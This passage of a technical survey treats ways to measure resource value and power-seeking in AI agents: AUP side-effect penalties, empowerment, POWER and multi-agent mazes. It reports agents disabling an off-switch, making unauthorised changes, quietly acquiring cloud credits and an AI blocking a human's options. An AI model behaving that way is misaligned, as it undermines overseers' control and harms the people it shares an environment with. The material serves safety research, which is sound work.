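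A tester faces the same choice. Suppose the caretaker removes the key after turn 3 instead of turn 1. Fetching the key on turn 1 gains 0.045 on average over waiting one turn, because the agent can still fetch it on turn 2. The gain over waiting until the key is gone is about 0.36, even if the agent that fetched the key also stands idle until turn 4. The smaller figure is relevant to why an agent didn't take the key on a particular turn. If the agent never took it, the larger figure is relevant because it is roughly what the agent gave up.

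Even with lookahead, stepwise inaction counts a delayed effect only when the agent sets it in motion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens its front door to go to the shop. If the agent doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. After that, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Similarly, if an agent set up a standing order to move cloud credits into its account every hour, the order would score highly when the agent placed it, but every later transfer would score zero because it would happen even if the agent did nothing. A tester who adds up only the scores logged after the order was placed could miss the acquisition entirely.

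In some settings, idleness is also a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The same problem arises in a business simulation where orders lapse while the agent waits. In such settings, carrying on with the job is usually a better baseline, and it brings the score closer to $W_R$, the worth of taking the resource compared with the best alternative. When the box is unlocked, for example, fetching the key scores 0 against waiting but −0.1 against opening the box.

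POWER needs no baseline because it scores a state, whereas AUP's differences score an action taken in a state against a baseline. In the environment with a dead end and two rooms, the agent cannot wait at the start, so a tester has to choose the baseline. At γ = 0.9, entering the right room scores 1.35 against shutting down and 0.64 against entering the left room, while the right room's POWER is 0.667 in either case. If all states have the same average reward, the signed score equals $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 8.1 here, times the difference in POWER between the resulting states. Action scores are easier to compare with a record of an agent's decisions, provided that the record includes the baseline used to compute them.

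### Experiments in small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five levels, each a small grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put for up to 20 steps. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number to every state and carried no information about what the designers wanted. Two of the levels were the off-switch and the vase on the belt. The other three tested whether the agent would jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, or stop a pallet already on its way to someone.

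Full AUP achieved the best outcome in all five tests, and removing any one of its design choices caused a failure. The agent disabled the off-switch when AUP counted only losses or did not look ahead. With the never-acted baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability failed on the switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed with AUP's baseline and absolute differences.

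They used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough for the agent to avoid jamming the crate. If the values of different goals were unrelated, they would have needed to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "leave the crate alone". They took the result as evidence that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together.

Turner and colleagues ran a harder test of this in the 2022 study. They trained an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals, let it act for ten steps, and then calculated how well it could do at each of 1,000 other random goals, counting what it had already collected. In the crate level, it did better than an ordinary agent for 780 of them. In the level with the person, it did better for only 493, and the median difference was slightly negative, although the mean was positive because some of the gains were large. Twenty goals were thus enough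 to make the agent cautious in both levels, but they did not reliably predict how well it could do at any other particular goal.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much larger setting called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, but damaging them does not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been had the agent never acted.

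The levels have billions of states, too many for the earlier methods. Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, and an independent random reward for every state would take far too much experience to learn. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent act randomly for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal and 3.9 million steps training on the AUP reward, during which the penalty's weight gradually increased.

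They compared it with the same learning algorithm (called PPO) trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | similar |

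The second task took an extra million steps. For each task, the agents were trained and tested on the same sets of eight levels, and the results varied considerably between sets.

A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state kept side effects low when nothing else in the level was moving. But it always reduced the agent's reward, and when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing. Another variant took its auxiliary goal from a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image. It halved side effects in the task with yellow cells but made no difference when the agent had to remove red patterns.

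### Why one goal was enough

Nobody has fully explained why a single auxiliary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern lowers the attainable value of a wide range of goals, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will detect the damage. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an informal account of the experiments, adds that large changes are often hard to undo. The agent's reward offsets the penalty for changes its task requires, so the penalty mainly discourages unnecessary ones. The penalty may also have happened to guide the agent toward the task, since in two of the tasks the penalized agent received more reward than the agent without a penalty.

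These explanations don't account for everything. In separate runs with one, two, four or eight auxiliary goals, the agent performed poorly with more than two, although extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds. Letting the network use more numbers to describe each view also usually made side effects worse, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn.

Even if one well-chosen goal is enough to avoid damage, it may not measure what a resource is worth. That is a much harder problem, because the measure has to get both the direction and the size of the change in value right. A penalty discourages an action if the auxiliary goal's value noticeably rises or falls, whether or not the change is typical of other goals, and λ can be tuned until the agent behaves well.

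Suppose a resource adds 0.9 for half of a long list of goals and nothing for the rest. The average gain is 0.45, but a tester who checks one goal will find either 0.9 or 0. To be 95% confident of coming within 0.05 of the average, the tester would need about 310 randomly drawn goals. A single goal gives an even worse estimate for the lever, because any one box shows a change of either +0.9 or −0.9 when the average is zero. One goal would still detect the lever every time if the test only had to flag a change. Turner and colleagues scored their agents on reward and damaged cells, so their results don't show how closely the penalty tracked an average over many goals.

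### Later work

AUP measures only what the agent itself could still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts it on this point with methods that protect someone else from harm. *Attainable Utility Preservation* also notes that effects far from the agent may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values. Both are drawbacks in a safety penalty, but they matter less in a measure of whether acquiring resources pays, because a change that doesn't affect what the agent can achieve is worth nothing to it.

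Some researchers now measure side effects without computing attainable utility. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks the actions of language model agents against an explicit statement of what the user authorised. Across 201 simulated office tasks and 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. This method can show whether an agent had permission, which attainable utility can't, but it doesn't show whether the agents gained anything by the changes.

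*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but extends it to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, by comparing expected auxiliary values under the agent's beliefs. One auxiliary goal it suggests is that the off-switch still works. The penalty is one of several ranked objectives, and the agent's ordinary task ranks last.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with any scoring function, such as ratings of each proposed action by smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the ratings of that action and those of a cautious default, and its weight rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the researchers' target.

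Using reviewers' ratings avoids the need to learn optimal values, which is the hardest part of AUP, and makes the method practical for language model agents. However, the measure no longer tracks what resources are worth to the agent. If reviewers rate an agent's transfer of cloud credits very differently from leaving them in the pool, the difference shows how unusual or alarming the transfer looked to them. It could be just as large for credits the agent cannot spend.

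## Empowerment as a measure that needs no goals

Empowerment depends only on the environment's transitions, whereas POWER, attainable utility and Heitzig and Potham's goal-counting measure all depend on someone's choice of goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can influence later states, and researchers have since used it to guide agents that have no reward function.

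### Actions as a signal

The definition comes from communication theory. It treats the agent's next $n$ actions as a message and the state $n$ steps later as what the receiver sees. The mutual information between them, in bits, is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state, on average. This depends on how often the agent uses each sequence of actions, so empowerment takes the frequencies that make it largest. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write it as

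$$\mathfrak E_n(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S_n\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\bigl[H(S_n\mid s)-H(S_n\mid A,s)\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the sequence of actions, $S_n$ the later state, $p(a)$ the frequencies, and $H$ the entropy, or uncertainty in bits.

In a deterministic world, the actions determine the later state, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. With $k$ reachable states, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof that chooses one action sequence for each reachable state and uses them all equally often.

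In the room with four boxes, after the caretaker has removed the key, an agent without the key can open either unlocked box or wait in one turn, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. An agent with the key can open any of the four boxes or wait, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits. The key therefore adds 0.74 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each meant to turn on a different lamp. If the buttons always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button turns on the wrong lamp a tenth of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits. If the buttons have no effect on which lamp comes on, the agent has 0 bits, even though either lamp may still light up. Jung and colleagues accordingly describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of later states an agent can bring about.

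### Why it appeals to testers

A tester who uses empowerment doesn't have to list tasks or defend a distribution over reward functions. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated taxi that carries passengers between four marked squares of a five-by-five grid. They computed its empowerment over three steps using only the rules of movement, including a 20% chance that a move goes astray. The effective number of states the taxi could bring about ranged from about 5 to about 16. It was higher in the centre of the grid than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination, because picking up or dropping off has an effect only there. The calculation thus identified the squares that matter for the taxi's job without any information about the job.

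What an agent can do may differ from what it thinks it can do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, computed from the true transitions, from subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about them. Spare cloud credits that an agent has never noticed may add to its objective empowerment but not to its subjective empowerment. If the agent leaves them alone, subjective empowerment is the relevant measure.

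### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and that the agent's discount factor plays no part in the choice. The number of steps can matter a great deal. If opened boxes stay open, the key adds 0.74 bits over one turn, 1.46 over two and 2 over four.

Empowerment doesn't always converge as the agent looks more steps ahead. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms but must return to the hall on the next move. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because it could end in either room, and 0 for an even number, because it must end in the hall. By contrast, POWER in the hall, with rewards drawn uniformly, approaches 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

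Turner and colleagues also describe two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon but different amounts of control. In a similar example with two buildings, the agent passes through one of two halls on its first move and settles in one of two rooms on its second. In the first building, the left hall leads only to the left room and the right hall only to the right room. In the second building, both halls lead to both rooms. The agent has two possible locations after any number of moves, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon. But an agent rewarded for passing through the left hall and for being in the right room can collect both rewards only in the second building. At γ = 0.5, with uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

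This is because this form of empowerment counts the states the agent could be in at one moment, while POWER also includes the rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues suggest repairing the measure by using the whole path instead of the final state. The first building has two paths and the second has four, so the repaired measure gives 1 bit and 2 bits respectively.

The two measures are still related. Turner conjectures that in a deterministic environment with an absorbing state (one the agent can't leave), a function of empowerment sets a lower limit on POWER. The intuition is that the agent can at least head for the best state it can reach.

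### Counting outcomes and counting goals

Empowerment has no explicit goals, but it treats every distinguishable outcome as worth counting. A bound that Heitzig and Potham prove makes the connection precise. For an agent that makes a single choice,

$$\mathfrak E\;\le\;\log_2\sum_{s'}\max_a P(s'\mid a).$$

The right-hand side adds up the agent's best chance of bringing about each outcome $s'$. It equals the goal-counting measure if every outcome is a goal, the agent is alone and fully rational, and the exponent ζ is 1. Both sides are 1 bit when the buttons always work. If the buttons fail a tenth of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits and the right-hand side falls to $\log_2 1.8\approx0.85$ bits.

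These assumptions are restrictive. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham prefer, the inequality can fail. For example, if chance alone decides which of two lamps comes on, empowerment is 0 but their measure is −1. The inequality can also fail for an agent that makes mistakes, because these lower the goal count but not empowerment. For sequences of decisions, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold.

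For a tester, the most important assumption is that every outcome is a goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example where it fails. A person has three steps and might want any of four things. A robot decides whether the person's actions operate a board of seven switches or bring about the four things. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8^3=512$ histories, or 9 bits. With the other setting, the person can attain at most one goal, at any of the three steps, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, even though the person could then attain none of the four goals.

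Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. If no history satisfies two goals at once, empowerment over whole histories has a lower bound that increases with the goal-counting measure. An agent with low empowerment can therefore reliably attain only a limited number of different goals, but an agent with high empowerment may still be unable to attain the goals on a tester's list.

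Even when every outcome is a goal, empowerment and the floor can rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments of this kind, with 50 states each. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.58, which means they ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way. That may be good enough for finding promising states, but it is poor for estimating how much a resource is worth.

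### Estimating influence from recorded behaviour

Computing empowerment directly requires the transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real website. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate a related quantity from records of what agents did. They call it effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s}\bigl[I(a;s_*\mid s)\bigr].$$

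Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $s$ is a state it visits, $a$ is its next action, and $s_*$ is a state a random number of steps later. The formula has no maximum.

Their estimator, EELMA, must handle text, where many sentences can describe the same state. It converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers and trains networks to pick out the true later observation from others taken from different records. The networks produce two scores, one using only the present observation and the other also using the action. The average difference between these scores estimates how much the action reveals about what follows.

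Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also compute empowerment directly by counting transitions. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly computed values. When they reworded the observations at random, EELMA remained accurate on the grid puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, one comparison shows small errors, but in another the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the directly computed value was 0.295.

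They then applied it to WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B). On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures of variety in the agents' behaviour did worse.

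Some high scores did not reflect useful control. On the forum site, Qwen left the simulation for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it finish tasks. In a set of retail customer-service tasks that all the models mostly failed, the smaller models scored higher because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages.

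In the experiment closest to resource-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with one step of memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username alone doesn't give access. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to flag moments when an agent gains access, without listing those moments in advance. A flag doesn't show that the agent took more than it needed, since the task in this experiment required logging in.

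Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exercises under its own policy, which can be far less than a resource would allow. An agent that holds the key scores 0 bits if it always opens the same box, because its action never varies, and 2 bits if it opens one of the four boxes at random. Song and colleagues got their agents to vary their actions by giving them many different goals. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the same grid puzzle fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

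This is a serious limitation for a test of restraint. GPT-4o-mini never managed to log in, so its 182 runs contain no information about what it could have done with access. The same would be true of an agent that could log in but chose not to. An estimate based on such runs would treat access as worthless because the agent didn't use it.

### When one agent's influence reduces another's

Influence, like POWER, can also depend on other agents. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built Disempower-Grid, a family of small grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goal squares, while an assistant learns to help the user. One version of the assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps with that.

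A program estimates each agent's empowerment by simulation. It tries each of the agent's possible first moves many times, while the others move at random, and then lets everyone move at random for two more steps. It compares where the agent ends up after each first move with where it ends up on average over all first moves. This measures how one move affects the agent's position three steps later. The original definition uses a maximum, which this estimate does not compute. The estimate also doesn't measure the influence of the route-planning program that the user and bystander follow during training.

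Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
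| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant parked on the bystander's goal square, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it didn't help the user. The difference is largest in the last row. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because its movements got in the user's way. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

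The layout generator searches for starting positions where boxes can hem the user in, so these rates don't measure how common the problem would be in ordinary shared spaces. But they show that increasing one agent's influence may reduce another's. A tester who scores only the agent that acquires the resource would miss this effect.

### When bits can stand in for worth

In some environments, a tester can use empowerment to calculate how much a resource is worth. Suppose the environment is deterministic, each goal rewards reaching one outcome, and all such goals are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives the number of reachable outcomes. The agent can reach five outcomes in one turn with the key and three without it. The two extra outcomes satisfy two of the four possible goals, so the key raises the chance of success by 1/2. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9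 gives 0.45, which equals the gain in average optimal value for a key that disappears.

Now suppose the key also unlocks a cupboard with 20 switches that affect nothing else, and the agent can flip one per turn. With the key, the agent can bring about 25 outcomes, so the key adds 3.06 bits instead of 0.74, but it is still worth 0.45 to an agent that wants a box opened. A sandbox could contain many resources like this, such as write access to a folder of display settings.

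The opposite error occurs when an action exchanges some options for others. Pulling the lever swaps the locked and unlocked boxes but leaves the number of available outcomes unchanged, so empowerment stays the same even if an agent with a particular target gains or loses a lot.

As with the lamp colours, the tester could correct the first error by merging the switch positions, but deciding which states to merge involves much of the work of choosing goals that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Empowerment is more useful earlier, for finding where in a sandbox new options open up, so the tester knows which resources to value against a list of goals.

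## Exact computation in small worlds, with one agent and with several

To calculate a resource's value for a list of goals, a program has to solve the environment once for each goal. It can do this as accurately as the tester likes if the environment is small enough for the program to store a value for every state.

### The procedure and its cost

The usual method is value iteration. For each goal it draws, the program sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly sweeps through the states, replacing each value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It then averages the results over goals and converts the average to POWER.

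The number of sweeps needed depends on the discount factor γ. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate of POWER after $k$ sweeps is therefore too low by at most $\gamma^{k-1}$. To come within 0.001, the program needs 67 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 689 at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

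The total work is

$$\text{updates} = N \times K \times S \times A \times B,$$

where $N$ is the number of goals, $K$ the sweeps per goal, $S$ the states, $A$ the actions in each state and $B$ the possible results of each action. A maze with 31 cells, five actions and no chance events needs about 2 billion updates for 18,500 goals at γ = 0.99, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes.

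A deadline can reduce the computation needed. The state must then include the time, so a 50-step job has 50 times as many states, but the agent never returns to an earlier one. The program can therefore start at the deadline and work backward, computing each state once, which takes as much work as 50 sweeps of the original maze. Heitzig and Potham use this method, called backward induction, to compute their power measure in small games.

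The program should also report its sampling error. With 95% confidence, the 18,500 goals keep the error within 0.01 for a single state, but keeping it within 0.01 for all 31 cells at once takes about 35,600 goals.

A tester usually cares more about the difference between two states' scores, and can estimate it with far fewer goals by using the same goals for both. If two cells are neighbours and γ = 0.99, the agent can step from either to the other, so their scores for any single goal differ by at most 0.01. About 740 shared goals are then enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.001. Drawing goals separately for each cell would require about 3.7 million goals per cell for the same guarantee. With a short list of tasks, there is no sampling error because the program can solve every task.

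### Junctions and central cells

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI did this calculation on several grids. The agent could move in the four compass directions or stay still. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

On a three-by-three grid, the centre had the most POWER and the corners the least. We can check this for a very impatient agent, for which only the next step matters, by counting its options and applying the $n/(n+1)$ rule for evenly drawn rewards. An agent in a corner has three options (two moves, or staying), one at an edge has four and one in the centre has five, so their scores are close to 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

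The next world was a maze of 31 cells. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), POWER was highest at the junctions, lower along the corridors and lowest at the dead ends, and a junction's location in the maze made almost no difference. For a far-sighted agent, location mattered a great deal, and POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent may need ten or more steps to reach the best cell from one, but never more than seven from the other. The same change appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

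"Gathered" describes the ranking of the cells by POWER more than the size of the gaps between them. Harris's animated map rescales its colours at each discount factor, so the brightest cell is always the one with the most POWER. In a maze where the agent can return from anywhere, every cell's POWER approaches 31/32 as γ approaches 1, so the gaps vanish. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of two cells ten steps apart can differ by at most 0.096.

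Gladstone AI has released the code as POWERplay, which can reproduce the published figures and run new grids. A tester could first try it, or any similar program, on the two-room environment, where the correct scores are known.

### Adding a resource to the state

A central cell is like a resource because an agent can reach many other places from it. But the agent can't carry it, spend it or run out of it, so these maps only show the value of a good position. To measure the value of holding a resource, the tester has to include the agent's holdings in the state.

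Suppose the maze contains a key and a locked door. The agent's cell no longer determines what the agent can do next, so the state must also record whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. That makes 31 × 2 × 2 = 124 combinations. If the agent can put the key down anywhere, the state must record where the key is, giving 31 × 32 × 2 = 1,984 combinations. If a caretaker removes the key at a fixed time, the state also needs a clock. In general, the state must include what the agent holds, where the other items are, and anything that affects whether the agent can still get them or what it must give up to do so.

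Once the state includes what the agent holds, the tester has to choose the random rewards more carefully. Suppose the agent can put on or take off a badge that opens nothing. The badge doubles the number of states. If each state has its own random reward, a patient agent's POWER rises from 31/32 to 62/63, for the same reason that extra lamp colours made a door look more powerful. To find out what a key is good for, the tester should let rewards depend on the agent's cell or on finished tasks, not on the key.

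How much the key adds to POWER depends on the distribution of goals. Suppose five of the 31 cells lie behind the door and an agent without the key can never reach them. For a very patient agent, the key adds only 0.006 if each cell's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but 0.16 if each goal rewards one randomly chosen cell.

### Other agents in the environment

What a key is worth also depends on who else might take it. Suppose a rival shares the room with the four boxes, and our agent learns its goal only after turn 1. If the rival takes the key for good after turn 1 with probability $q$, fetching it first is worth

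$$0.045 + 0.405\,q.$$

The two extremes are the earlier figures for a key that stays and a key that disappears. If the rival takes the key only when its own target is one of the two locked boxes, which is half the time, the key is worth about 0.25. The tester has to specify what the rival does before calculating any of these figures.

Once the tester has specified that, the problem is an ordinary one again. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each of the other agents follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state, agent $i$ faces a Markov decision process with transitions

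$$T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Bigl(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\Bigr)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's own action, $a_{-i}$ is a combination of the other agents' actions, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of agent $j$. The formula averages over what the others might do, and value iteration then works as before. If the others act on what they remember, their memories must be part of the state. If they are still learning, the transitions keep changing and the method's guarantee no longer holds.

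Assuming that every agent plays well does not always give a state a single value for each agent. The usual way to make this assumption precise is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria that give the same agent different amounts of reward.

Two agents with exactly opposed rewards are an exception, because each has a value it can guarantee whatever the other does. This guaranteed value can be much lower than what the agent could get against a weak opponent. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two such agents each choose between two moves at every step, with γ = 0.9. The first agent can guarantee a value of about 4.7 from the starting state. If the second agent picks the first of its two moves with probability 1/4 at every step, the first agent's best reply gives it a value of about 13.3.

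Heitzig and Potham avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They give each person in their model fixed beliefs about how other people behave, and assume that the person expects the robot to take the least helpful action it hasn't ruled out. This gives a unique solution in games that never return to an earlier state, but games with cycles may have more than one.

### POWER when everyone moves once

Under Turner's supervision, Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, defined POWER for games in which all the players move once, at the same time. Each player first receives a random goal $t_i$ and then chooses an action. With the strategies σ of all the players fixed, player $i$'s POWER is the reward it could expect from its best action, averaged over its goals:

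$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb E_{t_i}\Bigl[\max_{a_i}\,\mathbb E\bigl[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\mid t_i\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The inner average covers the other players' goals and actions. Player $i$'s POWER depends on how well it could do, so the strategy it actually plays has no effect on it.

Stavrianos then considers games in which the rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each call heads or tails, and the first wins a coin if the calls match, while the second wins it if they differ. If both always call heads, the first player wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2, although only one coin can be won. If both call heads three quarters of the time, each has a POWER of 0.75. If both call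 heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium, each has a POWER of 0.5, and the sum is 1.

As players get better, they make fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and their combined POWER shrinks toward the total reward available. Stavrianos suggests more generally that one agent's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. The theorem supports this only when the total reward is fixed. In a simulated market where agents can produce goods as well as trade them, one agent may gain without anybody losing.

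The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel may force the other to swerve. But POWER is computed with the other driver's strategy fixed, so giving up an option can never raise POWER.

### A human and an AI system in a maze

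*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) applied the idea to sequences of moves. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI system that learns much faster. For each pair of goals, the program first finds the best policy for H while A moves at random, then freezes H's policy and finds A's best response. Each agent's POWER is its average rescaled value when both follow these policies, again leaving out the current reward.

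The two scores therefore mean different things. A plays optimally against H, so its score is the best it can get against H's current policy. H still uses a policy suited to a randomly moving A, and might score higher with a new one.

Harris and Suo placed both agents in the 31-cell maze, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and drew the two agents' goals independently. They calculated the correlation between H's and A's POWER across those states. In a second version, the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, which left 930 states.

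| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

In all four cases, states that were good for A tended to be bad for H, although the two agents' goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default. It occurred even in the first row, where the agents could not compete for useful positions because they could pass through each other and stand in the same cell.

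The correlation in that row comes from how the goals were drawn. Every joint state had its own random reward for each agent, so H's reward depended on A's cell as well as its own. An impatient H can choose its next cell but can't predict A's, so the expected reward of each of H's moves is an average over A's possible moves. The more moves A has, the closer these averages are to 1/2, and the less H gains by choosing. If H has two moves and A has one, H's best expected reward averages 0.667. If A has two equally likely moves, that average falls to 0.617. A doesn't have this problem, because it can predict H's frozen policy.

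A junction therefore raises A's POWER and lowers H's, even though the agents are not competing for it. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlations in the first row would have been exactly zero.

In the second row, the agents can actually block each other. At γ = 0.1, both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves, and this made the correlation less negative. At γ = 0.99, blocking made the correlation more negative. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor that A was close enough to block, and H's POWER there was low. The advantage of blocking the corridor appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

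This is closer to what people fear from an agent that gathers resources, since A could shut H out of most of the maze. But A's incentive to trap H depends partly on the random rewards, which give A preferences about where H stands. If A cared only about its own cell, it would gain little from trapping H except a clear path.

Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on chosen examples. In early tests, they also found that the policy assigned to A while H is learning had a fairly strong effect. To measure competition over resources, a tester would need an item that only one agent can hold and goals that depend on what each agent does with it.

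### When the table gets too large

Every item that an agent may or may not hold doubles the number of states. With 1,000 positions and 20 such items, there are

$$1{,}000\times2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576{,}000$$

states, or about 1.05 billion. At eight bytes per value, one table takes up 8.4 gigabytes. With ten actions per state, no chance events, 689 sweeps and 18,500 goals, value iteration needs about $1.3\times10^{17}$ updates. A processor that made a billion updates per second would need just over four years. A thousand processors could share out the goals and finish in a day and a half, but with ten more items they too would need about four years.

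Adding a second agent raises the number of states to about $3.5\times10^{15}$, because there are a million pairs of positions and each of the 20 items may be with the first agent, the second or neither. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents. Garrido-Merchán calculates that ten agents with five actions each have nearly 9.8 million joint actions.

The structure of some worlds makes the table much smaller without losing accuracy. If the 20 items are interchangeable, like cloud credits, the state only needs to record how many the agent has. There are 21 possible numbers, so the billion states shrink to 21,000. If the items are upgrades that each require the one before, again only 21 combinations can occur.

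The same applies to interchangeable agents. If 20 other users each either draw on a shared pool or don't, the program can track just the number drawing on it, which takes 21 values instead of about a million combinations. For very large groups, researchers often replace the individuals with a continuous population. Garrido-Merchán gives an error for this approximation that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. That is 0.32 for ten agents and 0.01 for ten thousand, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the problem. The approximation may therefore suit a large simulated market, but not an office with a handful of agents.

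Independent parts reduce the computation even more. Twenty separate projects with ten states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, but a program that solves them one at a time handles only 200 states in total. This is exact only if the agent can act in every project at each step, the projects don't share a budget, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards from each. If the agent can work on only one project at a time, the sum of the separate values is an upper limit on what it can achieve.

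Systems whose parts influence one another in only one direction, without loops, are an intermediate case. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning on Graphs* shows that dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, can still find the optimal policy for a class of such systems.

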